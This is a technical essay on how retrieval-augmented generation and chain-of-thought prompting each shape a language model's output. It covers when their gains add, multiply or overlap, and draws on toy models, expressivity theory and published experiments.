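# Retrieval-augmented generation and chain-of-thought prompting: what each constrains in a language model's output, and when their gains combine

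## What retrieval and step-by-step reasoning each do to a model's output

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, both named between 2020 and 2022, are common ways to improve a large language model's output. RAG retrieves text from an external collection and adds it to the model's input. CoT prompting gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Engineers often combine them, expecting the retrieved documents to supply the facts and the reasoning steps to supply the logic. Whether their gains add up depends on how each one affects the text the model generates.

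A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(v))}{\sum_{w}\exp(\ell_t(w))}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is all the text so far, including the prompt, and $\ell_t(v)$ is the score of token $v$. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw, and appends it to the text. The model then computes the next distribution from the longer text, so every earlier word affects the next one, whoever wrote it. Because the exponential function is always positive, no token's probability is exactly zero.

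### Fetching text before the answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG and described its basic method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, 21 million in all. A neural network (the document encoder) turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second encoder embedded each question, and search software found the chunks whose embeddings had the largest inner product with the question's embedding. The generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, then received the question and a retrieved chunk joined end to end, and wrote the answer.

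The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over the $k$ best passages $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The first factor is the retriever's probability for the passage. The second, a product over tokens, is the generator's probability for the whole answer with that passage in its input. These terms are summed over passages, so an answer supported by several passages gains probability from each, and a passage the retriever rated poorly contributes little. Lewis and colleagues also built a variant that computes the sum separately for each token, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages.

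Most systems today do not compute this sum. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual arrangement, in which the software searches, reorders and filters the results, then puts the remaining passages and the question into one prompt, from which the model writes one answer. Every passage then affects every token of the answer. The model may work an irrelevant passage into its answer, so a search that returns too much can do harm, as can one that returns too little.

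Retrieved text can strongly steer a model's output. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each one, first with a 2016 Wikipedia index and then with a 2018 one, keeping the model's weights the same. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

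An answer is faithful to the extent that the supplied documents support it, whether or not those documents are true. In the same test, a system with the 2016 index that names a president who has since left office is faithful but wrong about 2018. RAG affects faithfulness directly, but it affects truth only through the quality of the collection. Wang and colleagues cite benchmark results in which models relied heavily on retrieved snippets whether or not they were correct, and add that models sometimes err even with perfect sources.

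### Writing steps before the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced few-shot CoT in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The prompt begins with a few worked examples, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, each with a question, a few sentences of working and then the answer. The model answers a new question in the same format. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, CoT raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models did not benefit. Google's 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, writing fluent steps that made no sense.

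A chain-of-thought prompt changes several things at once, so Wei and colleagues ran three controls to see which mattered. The scores below are for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K and MAWPS, an easier collection in which many problems take one or two steps.

| What the model writes | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation only, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
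| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |

The equation-only condition tests whether the sentences help only by leading the model to a formula. On easy problems, an equation alone gives about half of the benefit, and on GSM8K it gives none, apparently because the model cannot translate a complicated story into a formula in one step. The dots test whether extra tokens help just by giving the model more computation before it answers. The last condition puts the reasoning after the answer, so the answer cannot depend on it. If CoT worked only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, these examples should also have helped, but they did not.

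The dots result does not hold for some newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly, with no written reasoning first. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* showed that putting meaningless filler before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, even though the model had to answer without reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a similar effect with factual questions. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so length itself accounted for some of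 the gain. But no amount of filler matched real reasoning, and past about 2,000 tokens on the first set, more filler reduced accuracy. Wei and colleagues' broader conclusion that the content of the steps matters therefore still holds.

Models can be prompted to reason step by step without worked examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added only the words "Let's think step by step" and raised an early GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Their method calls the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning. The second gives the model the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to complete. The reasoning therefore affects the answer only as text in the input, just as a retrieved passage does. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge more than calculation, adding "Let's think step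 by step" lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Today's leading systems are mostly reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering, without being asked. A cue to think step by step is therefore mostly redundant for them. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added such a cue to the prompts of four reasoning models. Fact recall improved slightly, by a little over one point for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but the cue did not help on the MATH benchmark, where three of them got worse. Because a reasoning model reasons with or without the cue, an experiment that only removes the cue does not measure the effect of reasoning. The experimenter has to switch off the reasoning itself, which some models allow.

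### Shifting probabilities and forbidding tokens

Both techniques put extra text in front of the answer, and the notation shows how alike they are. Write $x$ for the question, $a$ for the answer, $z$ for the retrieved passages and $r$ for the written steps. A direct answer comes from $p(a \mid x)$, and retrieval replaces this with $p(a \mid x, z)$. With CoT the model writes some $r$ first, so the probability of an answer is a sum over everything it might have written:

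$$p_{\text{CoT}}(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

This has the same shape as the formula of Lewis and colleagues, except that the added text comes out of the model itself. In any single run the model draws one $r$ and goes where it leads. With both techniques in place the sum becomes

$$p_{\text{both}}(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, z)\, p(a \mid x, z, r)$$

The passages now appear twice. They affect the answer, and they also affect which steps the model writes on the way to it.

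In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the retrieved text makes tokens that agree with it more likely and others less likely, but it rules none out. Many sampling settings do discard the least likely tokens, but based only on their probability, not on whether they agree with the documents. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the RAG system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. It could piece the answer together from clues or draw on its parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without any documents. An extractive system, which can only copy a span of words from the passages, would have scored zero on those questions, but a RAG system's ability to go beyond the passages also lets it invent things.

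Written reasoning steps constrain the output in a different way. Once the model has written that two cans of three tennis balls make six, every later token depends on that six. The model can still contradict it, but a continuation that agrees is usually far more probable. This constrains how the model reaches its answer, but not what the answer may contain, and the effect is just as strong when a step is wrong.

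Constrained decoding is the technique that does forbid. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), which pairs it with RAG, describes the loop. Before each draw, a separate program goes through the vocabulary and checks for each token whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into a permitted output. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, and the software draws from what remains. If $A$ is the set of tokens that pass, the new distribution is

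$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u \mid y_{<t})} & \text{if } v \text{ is in } A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) makes the same distinction between prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting, which only change token probabilities, and masking, which removes continuations altogether. Masking can restrict the output to strings that fit a data format or to entries in a closed list. In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020), for example, the model could write only the title of an existing Wikipedia article.

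The guarantee covers only form. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reply can fit its required format and still be false. The mask that enforces the format also distorts the model's preferences. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that the mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to complete one. Suppose the only valid codes are A1 and B1. Without the mask, the model starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40%, but it puts 1 after A only 10% of the time and after B 90% of the time. It therefore writes B1 six times as often as A1 (36% against 6%). With the mask, it writes A1 60% of the time, because 1 is the only token allowed after A.

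### Errors of knowledge and errors of logic

The usual argument for combining RAG with CoT is that they correct different kinds of error. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), divides a model's plausible but wrong statements into two classes. Knowledge-based hallucinations lack factual support, conflict with the facts or fail to use relevant information. Logic-based hallucinations come from invalid inference or inconsistent steps, and can arise even when each fact is correct. The survey assigns retrieval to the first class and reasoning methods, including CoT, to the second. If each technique corrected only its own class, one would expect their benefits to add.

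Li and colleagues present the scheme as a way of organizing the literature, and say that it does not cover every cause of hallucination. Its categories overlap in both directions, and the largest overlap is that reasoning also repairs errors of knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it continue the text or answer a direct question. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without reasoning these models failed to recall 25–33% of them when the questions were reworded or reversed. Switching reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. Because every developer trains on Wikipedia, the result is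 little evidence about private files or last week's news, where there is nothing in the weights to recall.

Gekhman and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about a simple factual question, it rarely derived anything and mostly listed related facts. They extracted those facts, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. In effect, the model had retrieved a passage from its own weights, but nobody had checked the passage. CoT can therefore add factual errors as well as remove them, since the final answer was substantially more likely to be false when the reasoning contained an invented fact.

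Retrieval can make reasoning unnecessary when a document in the collection already states the conclusion, because the model only has to copy it. Retrieval can also fail for lack of reasoning. A standard search treats the question as one unit and looks for similar text. Wang and colleagues identify this as a weakness on multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining facts from two or more documents. Some systems address this by having the model reason before each of several searches.

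### One question in four versions

Two retrieved passages about Ernest Hemingway, which Lewis and colleagues use to illustrate their system, help show the overlap. According to one, his wartime experiences formed the basis for *A Farewell to Arms* (1929). The other gives *The Sun Also Rises* (1926) as his debut novel. We could then ask how many years after his debut Hemingway published the novel based on his time in the war, and the answer is three. Any current model will get this right unaided, so the example works better with an author obscure enough that a model might get it wrong.

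With neither technique, the prompt contains only the question, and the first token of the reply has to be the number. The model must identify two books, recall two dates and subtract, all in the computation that produces that token. If the reply is "four", the output doesn't show whether a date or the subtraction went wrong.

With retrieval only, both dates are in the input if the search found both passages, but neither passage contains the word "three". The model no longer has to recall anything, but it still has to match each description to the right book and subtract before it writes its first token. The passages may even make it more likely to answer with a number they contain, such as 1929. If the search returned only one passage, the other date has to come from parametric knowledge, as before.

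With CoT only, the model writes that the debut appeared in 1926, that the war novel appeared in 1929, and that the difference is three. Each step is easier to predict than the whole answer at once. But the dates still come from the weights, so if the model writes 1925 for the debut, it will subtract correctly and answer "four". Li and colleagues call this error propagation and count it among CoT's main weaknesses, though the written steps make the mistake visible.

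With both retrieval and step-by-step reasoning, the passages make the model likely to write 1926 and 1929 as the dates, and the written dates then make it likely to answer "three". The answer can still be wrong if the search misses a passage, a passage is false, or the model takes a date from the wrong sentence. If the model would have recalled the dates in its reasoning without the passages, they add nothing here.

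### Gain, additivity and interaction

Run a few hundred questions through the same four versions, with the same model, and the result is a two-by-two design: neither technique, each alone, and both. Call the four scores $S_0$, $S_R$ (retrieval only), $S_C$ (CoT only) and $S_{RC}$ (both). The gain from a technique is the score with it minus the score without it, in percentage points. Retrieval alone gains $S_R - S_0$, CoT alone gains $S_C - S_0$, and the joint gain is $S_{RC} - S_0$. The interaction is the joint gain minus the two separate ones, which simplifies to

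$$I = S_{RC} - S_R - S_C + S_0$$

When $I$ is zero the gains are additive. A positive $I$ makes them super-additive and a negative $I$ sub-additive. Grouping the terms differently gives a second reading:

$$I = (S_{RC} - S_R) - (S_C - S_0)$$

The interaction between retrieval and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is the gain from CoT when the model has retrieved documents minus the gain from CoT when it has none. Swapping the roles of retrieval and CoT gives the same number.

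Suppose a model scores 40% with neither technique, 60% with retrieval and 50% with CoT. If the gains were additive, the combination would score 70%. A score of 78% would mean an interaction of +8 points, and a score of 63% an interaction of −7. At 63%, CoT is still worth having because it adds three points to retrieval alone. It would do harm only if the combined score fell below 60%. Diminishing returns and actual damage both produce negative interactions, so all four scores are needed to tell them apart. What counts as zero interaction also depends on measuring gains in points. If each technique instead multiplied the score by a constant factor, the combination would reach 75%, which is an interaction of +5 points.

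Many published experiments lack one of the four scores. An ablation, which removes one part of a finished system to measure the drop in performance, typically yields $S_{RC}$, $S_R$ and $S_C$ but no $S_0$, and without $S_0$ the interaction could have either sign. Sampling error also makes $I$ hard to estimate, because $I$ combines the noise of four measurements. With 500 questions and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the four errors were independent, the interaction's standard error would be twice that, about 4.5 points. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces it, but a measured interaction of three or four points in a test of this size is still weak evidence of a real one.

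## Theory: when the two gains should add, multiply or overlap

Whether the interaction is positive, negative or zero depends largely on why the model was getting questions wrong. Three toy models with hypothetical numbers show how.

### Three toy models

Suppose a correct answer requires both having the right facts, with probability $f$, and reasoning correctly from them, with probability $g$. If the two are independent, the score is $f \times g$. Let retrieval raise $f$ from 0.5 to 0.9, and let CoT raise $g$ from 0.4 to 0.8. The model then scores 20% with neither technique, 36% with retrieval, 40% with CoT and 72% with both. The separate gains of 16 and 20 points add up to 36, but the joint gain is 52, so the interaction is +16 points.

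The extra points come from questions on which one technique alone achieves nothing. Without retrieval the model lacks the facts for half the questions, and better reasoning does not help with those, so CoT gains only 20 points. Once retrieval supplies the facts for 90% of questions, the same improvement in reasoning gains 36. If the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the relevant technique, the interaction simplifies to a product:

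$$I = (f_1 - f_0)(g_1 - g_0)$$

In this "both needed" model, then, the interaction is positive whenever both techniques help.

Now suppose that either technique can fix a failure by itself. A model that scores 20% fails on 80 questions in every 100. Retrieval fixes half of these, say because a document states the answer. CoT also fixes half, because the model recalls the answer once it starts writing down what it knows. Each technique alone therefore brings the score to 60%. If the two effects are independent, CoT would also fix 20 of the 40 questions that retrieval fixes, so both together reach 80%, not the 100% that adding the gains would give. The interaction is −20 points, one for each question that either technique can fix alone.

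Interference is a third possibility. In the "both needed" example, suppose the written reasoning draws the model away from its documents, so that its chance of using the right facts falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The combination then scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. That beats retrieval alone (36%) and CoT alone (40%), but the interaction is −8 points. If the chance fell only to 0.7, the gains would be exactly additive. If it fell below 0.5, CoT alone would do better than the combination. Later sections give measurements of this kind of interference.

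Real systems can mix these mechanisms, and the effects can cancel. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. To include that in the "both needed" model, let CoT raise $f$ from 0.5 to 0.7 when there are no documents. CoT alone then scores 56% instead of 40%, the other three scores stay the same, and the interaction is 72 − 36 − 56 + 20 = 0. The interaction is zero even though each technique partly depends on the other and partly duplicates it, so measuring zero doesn't show that the techniques work on separate problems.

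### Why the verdict depends on the scale

The interaction in points is only one way to compare the joint gain with the separate gains. The lower rows of this table show, for each of three scales, the score the combination would reach if neither gain changed the size of the other on that scale.

| | Both needed | Either suffices | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (%) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
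| Retrieval only (%) | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| CoT only (%) | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Both (%) | 72 | 80 | 48 |
| Interaction (points) | +16 | −20 | −8 |
| Both, if points added (%) | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Both, if success ratios multiplied (%) | 72 | 180 (impossible) | 72 |
| Both, if failure ratios multiplied (%) | 52 | 80 | 52 |

In the "both needed" model, retrieval multiplies the success rate by 1.8 and CoT doubles it, with or without the other, so the +16-point interaction disappears when gains are measured as ratios of success rates. In the "either suffices" model, each technique halves the failure rate, with or without the other, so the overlap disappears when gains are measured as ratios of failure rates. In the interference result, the combined gain is smaller than expected from the separate gains, whether measured in percentage points, success ratios or failure ratios.

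A score ceiling can by itself make two gains appear to overlap. Suppose a model scores 60% unaided and 85% with either technique. Additive gains would take it to 110%, so the interaction must be −10 points or lower, whatever the mechanism. Odds, the number of right answers per wrong one, have no upper limit. Each technique raises the odds from 1.5 to about 5.7, a factor of 3.8. Applying that factor twice gives odds of about 21, or a score of 95.5%. The interaction is then −14.5 points, even though the techniques don't interact on the odds scale.

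A positive interaction can also be hard to detect in a strong model. If the model already reasons correctly 95% of the time without writing any steps, CoT can add at most 0.05 to $g$. If retrieval raises $f$ by 0.4 as before, the interaction cannot exceed two percentage points, even on a task that needs both facts and logic.

All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite effect. In an output with three independent parts, the chance of getting each part right might be 60% with neither technique, 70% with retrieval, 80% with CoT and 90% with both, so the gains on each part are additive. But if the grader accepts only outputs with all three parts right, the scores become 21.6%, 34.3%, 51.2% and 72.9%, and the interaction is +9 points.

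Points are still the practical unit because they count extra correct answers, but they are a poor guide to mechanism when scores are near either end of the range. If CoT helps without documents and hurts with them, or the reverse, that pattern remains under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores.

### What written steps add to a fixed-depth network

The toy models take the gain in $g$ as given, but theorists have tried to explain where it comes from. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each working on all positions in parallel. The next token can depend on a very long input, but the model computes it through a chain of operations only about as long as the stack of layers. A task in which every step needs the result of the previous one may require a longer chain.

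Theorists usually make this exact by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, essentially all of which place a transformer that answers directly inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

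Written steps relax the limit because each new token is added to the input, where the next pass through the layers can use it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and after each one moves to a state from a fixed set. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

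In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that about $T$ written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with $T$ gates, where $T$ can be any polynomial in the input length. Each step computes one gate. Attention, the part of a layer that fetches information from other positions, looks up the two earlier values that feed the gate. The rest of the layer applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes down the resulting bit. This adds the bit to the input, so the next gate can use it without needing a deeper network. A row of dots adds no computed values to the input, which is how Li, Liu and colleagues explain why dots failed in the control by Wei and colleagues.

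They also trained small transformers from scratch. In one task, the model reads a list of permutations of five objects and has to work out their combined effect. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote out the partial results could solve the task. Those models had also seen more informative training data, so to control for this, they trained other models to predict the same partial results as labels without ever reading them back. These models could not solve the task well. On modular addition, which shallow circuits can do in parallel, low-depth models trained this way did well up to a reasonable input length.

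The theorems rest on some idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, plus a slightly generalized normalization step. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that the softmax attention used in real models can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, if given unlimited steps. The limits on direct answers are partly conditional. If numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the claim that written steps add power depends on conjectures about circuit classes, and in August 2026 it was still open whether the class TC⁰ contains every polynomial-time problem. For constant precision, Li, Liu and colleagues prove that written steps add power without relying on such conjectures.

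A bigger gap between these results and practice is that they prove suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and they concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. A modern network can easily subtract one publication date from another in a single pass, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain a failure at that task.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, offer an explanation that does apply to short problems, which is that CoT helps by breaking an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. For example, 7 × 26 is unlike anything in the training data of a model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition. But the model can reach the answer through familiar steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

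It also lets mistakes spread. If the model writes 13 for the first product, it goes on to 130 and ends at 172, turning an error of one into an error of ten. Zhang and colleagues bound the expected error by a sum of two terms. The first is the error on the final sub-question when every earlier step is right. The second is the extra error from the model's own earlier answers leading it to a different final sub-question. This second term can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how strongly each step magnifies earlier mistakes. Without stability conditions, it can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is nearly perfect on every individual question. Their framework treats retrieved documents as part of the input and does not analyze them separately. But a date misread from a passage in the first step would spread in the same way as the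 13, which is one way the combination could lose some of its expected gain.

If a fact is not in the weights and does not follow from the question, a longer chain of thought will produce it only by luck. Questions about private files or recent events that also take several steps of reasoning therefore come close to the "both needed" model.

### How far documents can replace reasoning

Retrieval may raise $g$ as well as $f$, since documents often contain conclusions that the model would otherwise have to derive. Liu, Lin and Liu (2024), in *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?*, analyze this with a tree. The answer is at the top, each node below it is an intermediate result, and the height of the tree is the number of layers the model needs. A document can replace a node by supplying its result, which also makes any lower nodes that fed only that node unnecessary. In their example,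 three well-placed documents remove a whole level of a four-layer tree and everything beneath it, so the model needs a depth of only two.

Liu and colleagues show that such removals normally stop spreading before a few documents can replace most of the reasoning. Many lower nodes feed several higher ones, and a node stays necessary as long as one of the nodes it feeds is still in use. For the tree shapes they consider, the spread continues only if documents can replace at least about 70% of the results in a layer. That is unlikely near the top of the tree, because searches mostly return basic information. They conclude that retrieval lets a model that can handle problems of depth $l$ handle depth $l + c$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the quality of the documents. The exception is when a search happens to return the answer or something close to it. CoT, by contrast, can add depth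 with every step.

These results depend on an assumption about the cost of reading. If deriving a result takes $l$ layers, extracting it from a document takes only $\lambda l$ layers, with $\lambda$ less than 1. Irrelevant text undermines this. If the model needs $t$ further layers to work out which passages matter, reading pays off only when

$$\lambda l + t < l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad l > \frac{t}{1-\lambda}$$

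If $\lambda = 0.5$ and $t = 6$, for example, documents would help only with results that take more than 12 layers to derive, because the model could produce simpler results faster by itself.

Filtering may need many layers because attention compares tokens in pairs, while judging whether a word is relevant can involve three tokens. Suppose a passage says that Alice is exhausted but Bob is excited, and the question is how Bob feels. To discard "exhausted", the model has to connect that word with both Alice and the Bob in the question. Liu and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot make such judgments when the input is long relative to the layer's capacity. For several layers they rely on a conjecture, so their broader conclusion that filtering needs many layers is unproven.

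Their experiments test the effect of noise but not the claim about depth. On a subset of Natural Questions, Llama 3 answered 62% of questions correctly when it had only the document with the answer, and 41% when a distracting document was added. Both prompts put the question before the documents. Repeating the question after the documents raised Llama 3's score with the distracting document to 53%, but lowered the score of another model, Vicuna, from 52% to 44%.

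Liu and colleagues treat retrieval and CoT as alternatives and do not analyze them together, but under their argument each could make the other more or less useful. CoT should make documents more useful, because a model that can write notes about which passages matter no longer has to do all its filtering within one pass. But a document that states an intermediate conclusion saves the model some steps, which reduces the benefit of CoT.

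### Joining facts across several documents

A multi-hop question needs several facts, and missing any one of them can lead to a wrong answer. If a question in the "both needed" model requires two independent facts, each with a 0.5 chance of being available without retrieval and 0.9 with it, retrieval raises the chance of having both from 0.25 to 0.81. The interaction then grows from +16 to about +22 points.

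This treats the facts as separate lookups, but often the model must first discover which facts it needs. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as finding a path through a network of facts. To connect Alice with Italian food, for example, a system needs the links "Alice likes pizza" and "pizza is an Italian food". The model knows some links from training. It can also give a retriever the name of any entity, and the retriever returns a random true link from that entity.

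The number of queries depends on how well connected the model's existing knowledge is. In the random networks studied, if the known links join a large share of the entities into one cluster, the expected number of queries stays constant as the network grows, because the system only has to link the two entities in the question to that cluster. If the known links form only small, separate clusters, the number of queries grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of the number of entities, which would mean on the order of 1,000 queries for a million entities. Even a short path then takes many queries to find, because the system has to search among many wrong turns.

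A model that knows a lot may still need many retrieval queries if the missing fact is a bottleneck. Blum and colleagues construct a network in which the model knows every link except the only bridge between two halves. Finding that bridge takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole network. They list as a limitation that real search engines do better than random links, since they look for text that resembles the query. The analysis still gives a reason to expect more from retrieval when the model already knows the subject fairly well than when it knows little.

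They also consider a model that proposes a chain of links from memory for a checker to confirm. If each link is correct with probability at least $r$, a chain of $c$ links is entirely correct with probability at least $r^c$. With $r = 0.9$ and four links, this minimum is about 66%.

### Models that need both

Recurrent neural networks provide the clearest proof that reasoning with retrieval can succeed where reasoning alone fails. They process text one token at a time and keep a memory whose size does not grow with the text, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) shows that CoT makes recurrent networks more powerful, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. But it also shows that when the memory is small relative to the input, no amount of CoT lets them reliably report which token stood at a given position.

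The proof is a counting argument. One person runs the network over a long random text and passes only the contents of its memory to a second person, who then asks about a position in the text. If the network could answer correctly for every position, the second person could rerun it from that memory for each one and reconstruct the entire text, which is impossible if the memory holds fewer bits than the text. Written reasoning happens after the handover and can use only what is in the memory, so its length makes no difference.

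The same obstacle affects problems that do not look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a graph of points and connecting lines is a tree, in which exactly one path joins each pair of points. Wen and colleagues prove that recurrent networks with small memories cannot solve this problem however much CoT they use, but a transformer of constant size can solve it by writing out a walk through the points.

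Wen and colleagues then let the recurrent network search. It writes a search pattern, and software returns the first match from the text so far. With this tool and CoT, a recurrent network with a very small memory can solve every problem that is solvable in polynomial time. It writes each change to its working data into the text as a note, and searches for the latest note when it needs the value again. A less flexible tool, which only returns the token following a given token, does not close the gap. Wen and colleagues call their method in-context RAG, but it searches the model's own input and output, not an outside collection. They note that no training data exists for this kind of search.

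In their experiments on the tree problem, neither recurrent networks nor transformers learned to answer directly. With CoT, the recurrent networks' accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points. With search and reasoning together, all models were almost perfect. This looks like an extreme case of the "both needed" model, but the experiments did not test search without reasoning, so they can't be used to measure the interaction.

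A related theorem suggests that the timing of retrieval matters. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi et al., 2025) studies fixed-memory models on tasks whose range of possible outputs grows with the size of the problem, such as adding ever longer numbers. Beyond some size, a model's error rate cannot fall below a fixed floor if it uses only CoT, or if it makes just one tool call, however much it reasons before and after. A model that can alternate freely between reasoning and tool calls can learn to solve any tractable task of this type at any length, given suitable training examples. A recurrent model called Mamba, trained this way on additions of up to five digits, could add 1,000-digit numbers. Standard RAG, which searches once before the model answers, is closer to the single-call case.

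These results don't carry over directly to transformers, because attention already lets them look up earlier text. They matter more for systems that replace some or all attention with recurrent layers to save memory. Wen and colleagues tested three models of about 1.3 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. They kept 350 questions that all three answered correctly when given only the two necessary paragraphs. Adding up to six other paragraphs in random order hurt every model, and it hurt the purely recurrent one most. When the necessary paragraphs always came last, performance stayed stable. A model may therefore be unable to use a document in its prompt, and the toy models' $f$ has to cover both finding a fact and picking it out of the input.

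In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that models combining attention and recurrent layers can express tasks that neither attention nor their recurrent layers can express alone, including some related to running computer code. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which the model follows a series of updates to a pointer and then fetches the value it points to. The recurrent layers are suited to following the updates, and attention is suited to fetching the value.

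Benchmark results followed the theory only loosely. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters matched a comparable transformer on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. But on code, the area closest to the theorem, it scored 17.1 against the transformer's 19.6 at the end of initial training. It led only after a further training stage, by 32.9 to 32.1.

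## Experiments that switch retrieval and reasoning on and off

Under the "both needed" model, retrieval and chain-of-thought prompting should interact little on a task where either technique helps little. Testing each technique separately therefore gives a rough idea of which tasks to test for a joint gain.

### Where each technique helps alone

The broadest evidence on CoT comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, models scored almost the same with CoT as with direct answers unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps correctly, which dedicated solver software did even better. The finding is probably out of date for knowledge questions,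 because Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues have since shown that reasoning helps newer models recall facts.

Retrieval shows nearly the opposite pattern. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and gave them five passages from a separate part of the same web text. This helped on two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and NQ-Open. Asked when Australia first elected a prime minister, for example, a model changed its answer from 1977 to the correct 1901. Retrieval made little difference on the math problems of GSM8K, where the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, with an occasional useful unit conversion. Adding the correct answer to the search query improved results on SimpleQA but barely changed them on GSM8K, so better searching would not have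 fixed the problem.

These models are very small by current standards. On the factual questions, the share of exactly correct answers hardly varied, so the gains are mostly in the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Accuracy did change on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more from retrieval than smaller ones.

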